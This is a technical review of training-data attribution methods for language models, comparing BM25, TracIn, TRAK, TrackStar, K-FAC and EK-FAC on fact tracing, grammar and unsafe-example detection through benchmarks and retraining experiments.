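Text that never states a fact can still make a model more likely to produce it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which means finding sources that support an output, from contributive attribution, which means finding the data that shaped the model. Influence functions and TracIn are contributive methods, but in fact tracing they are judged by a corroborative standard.

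### BM25's early lead

The first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing came from Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Nobody knows which pretraining document taught a model a given fact, so they taught the facts themselves:

1. Take encyclopedia sentences annotated with the facts they state, and mask the subject or object of each fact.
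2. Fine-tune mT5-base, a language model that had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining, to fill in the masked words.
3. Keep the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The correct answer had to be missing from its top three guesses before and in first place after.
4. Ask about each fact in a standard phrasing, and check how highly each method ranks the sentences that state it.

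Ranking every example in the FTRACE-TREX dataset by gradient took too much computation, so Akyürek and colleagues ranked a short list for each query. It contained every supporting example, BM25's top 100, 100 examples with the same answer and 100 random ones. BM25's result is exact because the list includes the examples it ranks highest. The results of the other methods are upper limits, because the list may leave out unsupporting examples that they would rank highly.

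They also built a synthetic dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, from 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and each relation had several phrasings, so a query often shared few words with the text that answered it. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank and, for the synthetic facts, the share of the top ten that stated the fact.

| Method | Real facts, pretrained model | Real facts, fine-tuned model | Synthetic facts | Synthetic facts, top ten |
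|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 52% |
| TracIn | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| Representation similarity | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 97% |
| TracIn plus similarity | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 98% |

BM25, which does not use the model, did best on real facts. TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining than with those from fine-tuning, although the model had supposedly learned these facts in fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the model may have nearly learned many of the answers in pretraining, so the fine-tuning gradients revealed little. This saturation cannot occur with invented facts, and on those TracIn did better than BM25.

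BM25's lead came partly from shared wording. *FTRACE-TREX*'s queries come from templates that reuse the names in the training sentences, and *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that paraphrasing the queries sharply lowered BM25's precision and recall. TracIn relied on a different shortcut, tending to retrieve sentences with the same masked word as the query.

TracIn's perfect score on invented facts is also less impressive than it looks, because a short list makes the task much easier. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with TRAK, its mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per query to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

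### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Park and colleagues tested whether the model had learned facts from the sentences annotated as their source. On FTRACE-TREX, TRAK found the annotated sentences with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42, compared with 0.09 for TracIn and 0.77 for BM25. They then took 50 facts that mT5-small had learned, removed the training text that each method ranked highest for them, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on the facts fell by 34% after they removed the text ranked highest by TRAK and by 10% after they removed the text ranked highest by BM25. Removing every annotated sentence lowered it by only 12%.

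The last result is the most informative because the model kept most of the facts after losing all the text known to state them. Some annotations may be missing, but Park and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference. They suggest two other explanations. A model can combine facts, so that "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt" together answer a question about the pyramid's country. It can also learn a pattern from text such as "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" and work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

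The 34% figure depends on how one runs TRAK. When Yu and colleagues ran the published version on a single model instead of an ensemble, removing the text it chose did less damage than removing the text BM25 chose. A poor result on fact tracing therefore doesn't show whether a method can find influential text.

### TrackStar

Fine-tuning experiments leave out the stage in which models learn most of their facts. Chang and colleagues pretrained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, then searched all 365 million passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, computes a score in five steps:

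1. Take the gradient of each text's loss, summed over its tokens.
2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt V$, the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser has already estimated.
3. Project the result to about 65,000 numbers with a random matrix $P$.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ plays the part of the curvature.
5. Divide by the length of the result. The score is the dot product of the training vector and the query vector.

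Written out, with $g$ as the gradient, the vector for each text is

$$\bar G(z)=\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert},\qquad G(z)=R^{-1/2}P\,\frac{g(z)}{\sqrt V},\qquad R=\lambda R_{\text{query}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}.$$

$R$ is the unusual part because it mixes the gradients of the training texts with those of the queries. All queries about countries share the words "is located in the following country", and without the mixture, text that resembles this template takes many of the top ranks. Including $R_{\text{query}}$ shrinks the directions that the queries have in common, and raised the mean reciprocal rank on encyclopedia sentences from 0.295 to 0.365.

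The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and the text-embedding model Gecko, two search methods that don't use the language model. The "rise" columns give the tail-patch results, measured as the increase in the correct answer's probability, in percentage points.

| Text chosen by | Encyclopedia, reciprocal rank | Encyclopedia, rise | Web text, reciprocal rank | Web text, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
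| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41 | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90 | 0.338 | 2.11 |
| Annotation | | 0.52 | | |

TrackStar was much better than the search methods at finding text that changes the model's answer, but much worse at finding text that states the fact. Even sentences annotated as stating the fact changed the model's answer less than the text TrackStar chose. But the tail-patch test tends to favour gradient methods and starts from the finished model, so it is weaker evidence about which text originally taught the model the fact.

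Chang and colleagues also examined the passages TrackStar retrieved. For facts that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the web text, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the two names. Over all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Such passages may just make the answer more likely whatever the question is. Other passages support the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Some are noise, such as a page that repeats "this entry is only available in English" many times.

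The same analysis helps explain wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the queries wrong, and for 28.5% of these TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many were not really errors. For example, the benchmark expected "comedian" as Ricky Gervais's occupation and the model answered "actor", which is also true.

### Training with and without the relevant text

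An annotation says what a sentence states, but not whether the model needed it. Sindlinger and colleagues, in November 2026, addressed this by training pairs of models. For each property, which was either a rule of grammar or a set of facts, they did the following:

1. Split the training text into sentences that contain the property and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property.
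3. Keep the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong, which suggests that the first model learned them from the removed sentences.
4. Compute influence scores for these items on the first model, and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contain the property.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For the tests on facts, they also trained one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled five million sentences to rank, and for the tests on facts they added every relevant sentence.

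Each test item is a pair, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking uses the difference between a training sentence's influence on the correct version $s^+$ and on the incorrect version $s^-$:

$$\Delta\mathcal I(z)=\mathcal I(z,s^+)-\mathcal I(z,s^-).$$

Influence through the words the two versions share should largely cancel, leaving the influence on the rule itself. The next table gives the highest precision any of the three influence methods reached with the largest models.

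| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Highest precision in the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Wh-islands (limits on moving question words) | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% | About equal |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% | Lower |
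| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | Right and wrong answer | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Right and wrong answer | 26% | Lower |

BM25's results mostly follow from how the contrast works. A BM25 score is a sum over the words of the query, so the words that both versions contain cancel exactly. For the reflexive pair, what remains is

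$$\mathrm{BM25}(s^+,z)-\mathrm{BM25}(s^-,z)=b_{\text{himself}}(z)-b_{\text{herself}}(z),$$

where $b_w(z)$ is the contribution of word $w$. The top-ranked sentences are then those with "himself", and nearly any such sentence counts as a hit. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the same subtraction leaves France minus Germany. BM25 then ranks sentences about France highly whether or not they mention Paris. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct version alone, BM25 did much better on facts. Its 100% and its low scores on facts therefore say little about text search in ordinary use.

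An engineer investigating a model's answer usually has no incorrect version to compare with the correct one. Ranking by the correct version alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but not for reflexives and negative polarity items. In practice, influence scores may therefore miss relevant sentences that subtracting the incorrect version's score would find.

K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties. TrackStar was best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and plain gradient similarity was weakest overall. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one training run per setting, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

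### Sentences with only half of a fact

One possible cause of the low precision on facts is that the models barely depended on the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues removed. With the largest model, removing sentences with negative polarity items lowered accuracy on those items from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the sentences about facts lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by only 3.7 percentage points for the openly licensed text and 3.2 for Wikipedia. That left 52 and 261 facts, respectively, for the attribution test, out of 7,731 in the original benchmark.

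Removing sentences even corrected some answers. With "Warsaw" gone from much of the text, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. A fact can therefore pass the test in step 3 because the probabilities of competing answers changed, rather than because the model had learned the fact from the removed sentences.

On Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten named only one of the two entities in the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. Sentences with a single name are far more common, and they can teach the model that an answer is likely in general. Other high-ranking sentences expressed the relation without the right names, for instance by giving the capital of a different country.

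Some of the single-name sentences rank highly because of how the scores are computed rather than because of the model. Normalising the gradients favours very short texts, and about 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The precision figures count every sentence without the property as a miss, but many of the misses were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but its pronoun agrees with the subject. Sindlinger and colleagues did not remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, so their experiment can't show which of these misses helped the model.

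### Indirect evidence for grammar

In October 2026, Dai and colleagues ran that missing test for grammar. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena and looked for indirect evidence, meaning sentences that help a model learn a rule without containing the construction itself. For each phenomenon, they ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, then retrained the model without the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences that did not contain the construction.

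A model either prefers the grammatical sentence or doesn't, and a yes-or-no result has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute. If $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, the query is the loss

$$\ell=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad\frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The derivative is −0.5 at $m=0$ and about −0.02 at $m=4$. Pairs that the model already gets right with high confidence therefore contribute little to the scores, which mostly reflect the harder pairs.

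They repeated the experiment with five 67-million-parameter models that differed only in their random initialization. Each retrained model started from the same parameters as its original and saw the remaining sentences in the same order, which removes much of the noise from random seeds. They trained 270 models in total for the comparison.

For all 15 phenomena in all five models, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. So did removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction, in the five phenomena that had enough of them. However, these sentences were a random sample, and many others containing the construction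 stayed in the training data.

The effect was also specific. Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. This supports the method much more strongly than a readable list of top-ranked sentences would, because removing text that was only generally useful would have lowered accuracy on every phenomenon.

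The sentences resembled the rule more in structure than in vocabulary. One test used pairs such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence with "itself". The indirect evidence for it included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive but no relative clause. Such sentences met the structural conditions for a phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Their BM25 scores, which measure word overlap, were only 15 to 33% higher than those of random ones.

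For most phenomena, less than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall contained the construction, and the median was 5.7%. The retraining results show that a sentence can lack the construction and still matter, so these low shares don't necessarily mean the scores failed, even though they would look like failure by the precision measure of Sindlinger and colleagues. Precision is also naturally lower over 60,000 sentences than over ten.

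Three things limit the result. The largest drops were mostly in phenomena that the models had hardly learned, including one on which their accuracy was only 31%. Accuracy on these phenomena may depend on quirks of the test sentences, which come from the same templates as the queries that Dai and colleagues used for ranking. They also didn't check by hand whether the filters missed some sentences with the construction. And removing 60,000 sentences at once measures their combined effect, so it doesn't show that any one of them mattered much.

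### Whether wording matters less in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models, the smallest with 810 million parameters. For the smallest model, the influential text often shared words with the query, while for larger models it was more often related by theme. But influence still depended on word order. If a training text mentioned a query's key phrases in reverse order, its influence fell almost to zero, even though it stated the same thing. This makes sense for a model trained to predict the next word, since a text that names George Washington first doesn't train the model to produce his name after "the first President".

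Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function rather than against retraining. They also used some text matching to narrow down the candidates, which favours documents that share words with the query. They are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the AI assistant that wrote many of the queries' answers, because it was larger than any model they studied.

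Models may also draw on different kinds of text for facts and for reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank a small sample of the pretraining data for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. A document with the answer was among the 500 most influential for 30 to 55% of factual questions. Answers to mathematical reasoning questions rarely appeared in the top 500. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code, and the same documents often influenced several questions of one type. The sample may have left out documents that taught a fact, so the 30 to 55% may understate what the method could find in the whole corpus.

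Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top-ranked passages stated the fact more often as models got larger and were trained on more text. This is compatible with Grosse and colleagues' results, because a passage can state a fact in different words from the query. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, precision on reflexives fell with more training text, and more of the top-ranked sentences showed related constructions instead. The amount of text made only a modest difference for the other properties. The models trained on more than 1.3 billion tokens were also larger, so the effects of text amount and model size are hard to separate.

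Influence seems to depend less on exact wording in larger models, but the evidence comes mostly from reading what the methods retrieved. A better test would repeat Dai and colleagues' removal experiment at several model sizes and compare the damage from removing the sentences BM25 retrieves with the damage from removing influential sentences.

### How far the ranking of methods depends on the task

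In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used the same models to compare attribution methods for several uses. In the fact test, they replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make the test harder for text search. In the safety test, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method found them. A harder version added safe replies to toxic requests, which look much like the unsafe examples.

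These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B. The first column is the share of supporting documents that appeared in the top 50, and the other two are the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Facts | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples among safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.236 | | |
| Representation similarity | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.465 | 0.550 | 0.302 |
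| Gradient cosine | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| LESS | 0.573 | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | 0.485 | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Gradient cosine found the most facts, and representation similarity found the most unsafe examples. By mean reciprocal rank, however, EK-FAC was the best method on facts for this model, at 0.881. Once the wording no longer gives the answer away, attribution clearly beats BM25 on facts, but it doesn't consistently beat representation similarity, which did better than several gradient methods on this model and tied with the best one on Llama-3.1-8B. Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution consistently beats simpler baselines in this setting is therefore too broad.

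All the attribution methods did worse when safe replies to toxic requests were present, while WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had partly been detecting the subject and style of a conversation rather than whether the reply was harmful. When used to choose training data for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, gradient cosine gave an accuracy of 58.4%, below the 60.2% average for random selection, while a method based on representations reached 62.4%.

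An experiment on toxicity also shows that a bad result may come from scoring whole documents instead of tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe the experiment, which Coalson and colleagues ran on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and with isolated odd words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and instead suppressed about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

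*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (November 2026) directly compares the rankings from 12 methods on five fine-tuning tasks and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models and shared words. Rank correlations were low between methods from different families and moderate within the gradient family.

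The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used a separate embedding model. Agreement varied more between tasks than between models. On general instruction data, two gradient methods agreed 11 to 20 points less often than on the other tasks. On instruction data, BM25 often matched documents because they used the same prompt template.

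Part of this disagreement may not matter. The comparison used 1,000 random documents per task, most of which probably had little to do with any one query, and two good methods could order irrelevant documents quite differently. The study also doesn't retrain any models, so it can't show which family is right. But it counts against a common way of saving computation, shortlisting documents with BM25 and then ranking only those by gradients. If the two methods favour different documents, the shortlist may leave out documents that the gradients would rank first.
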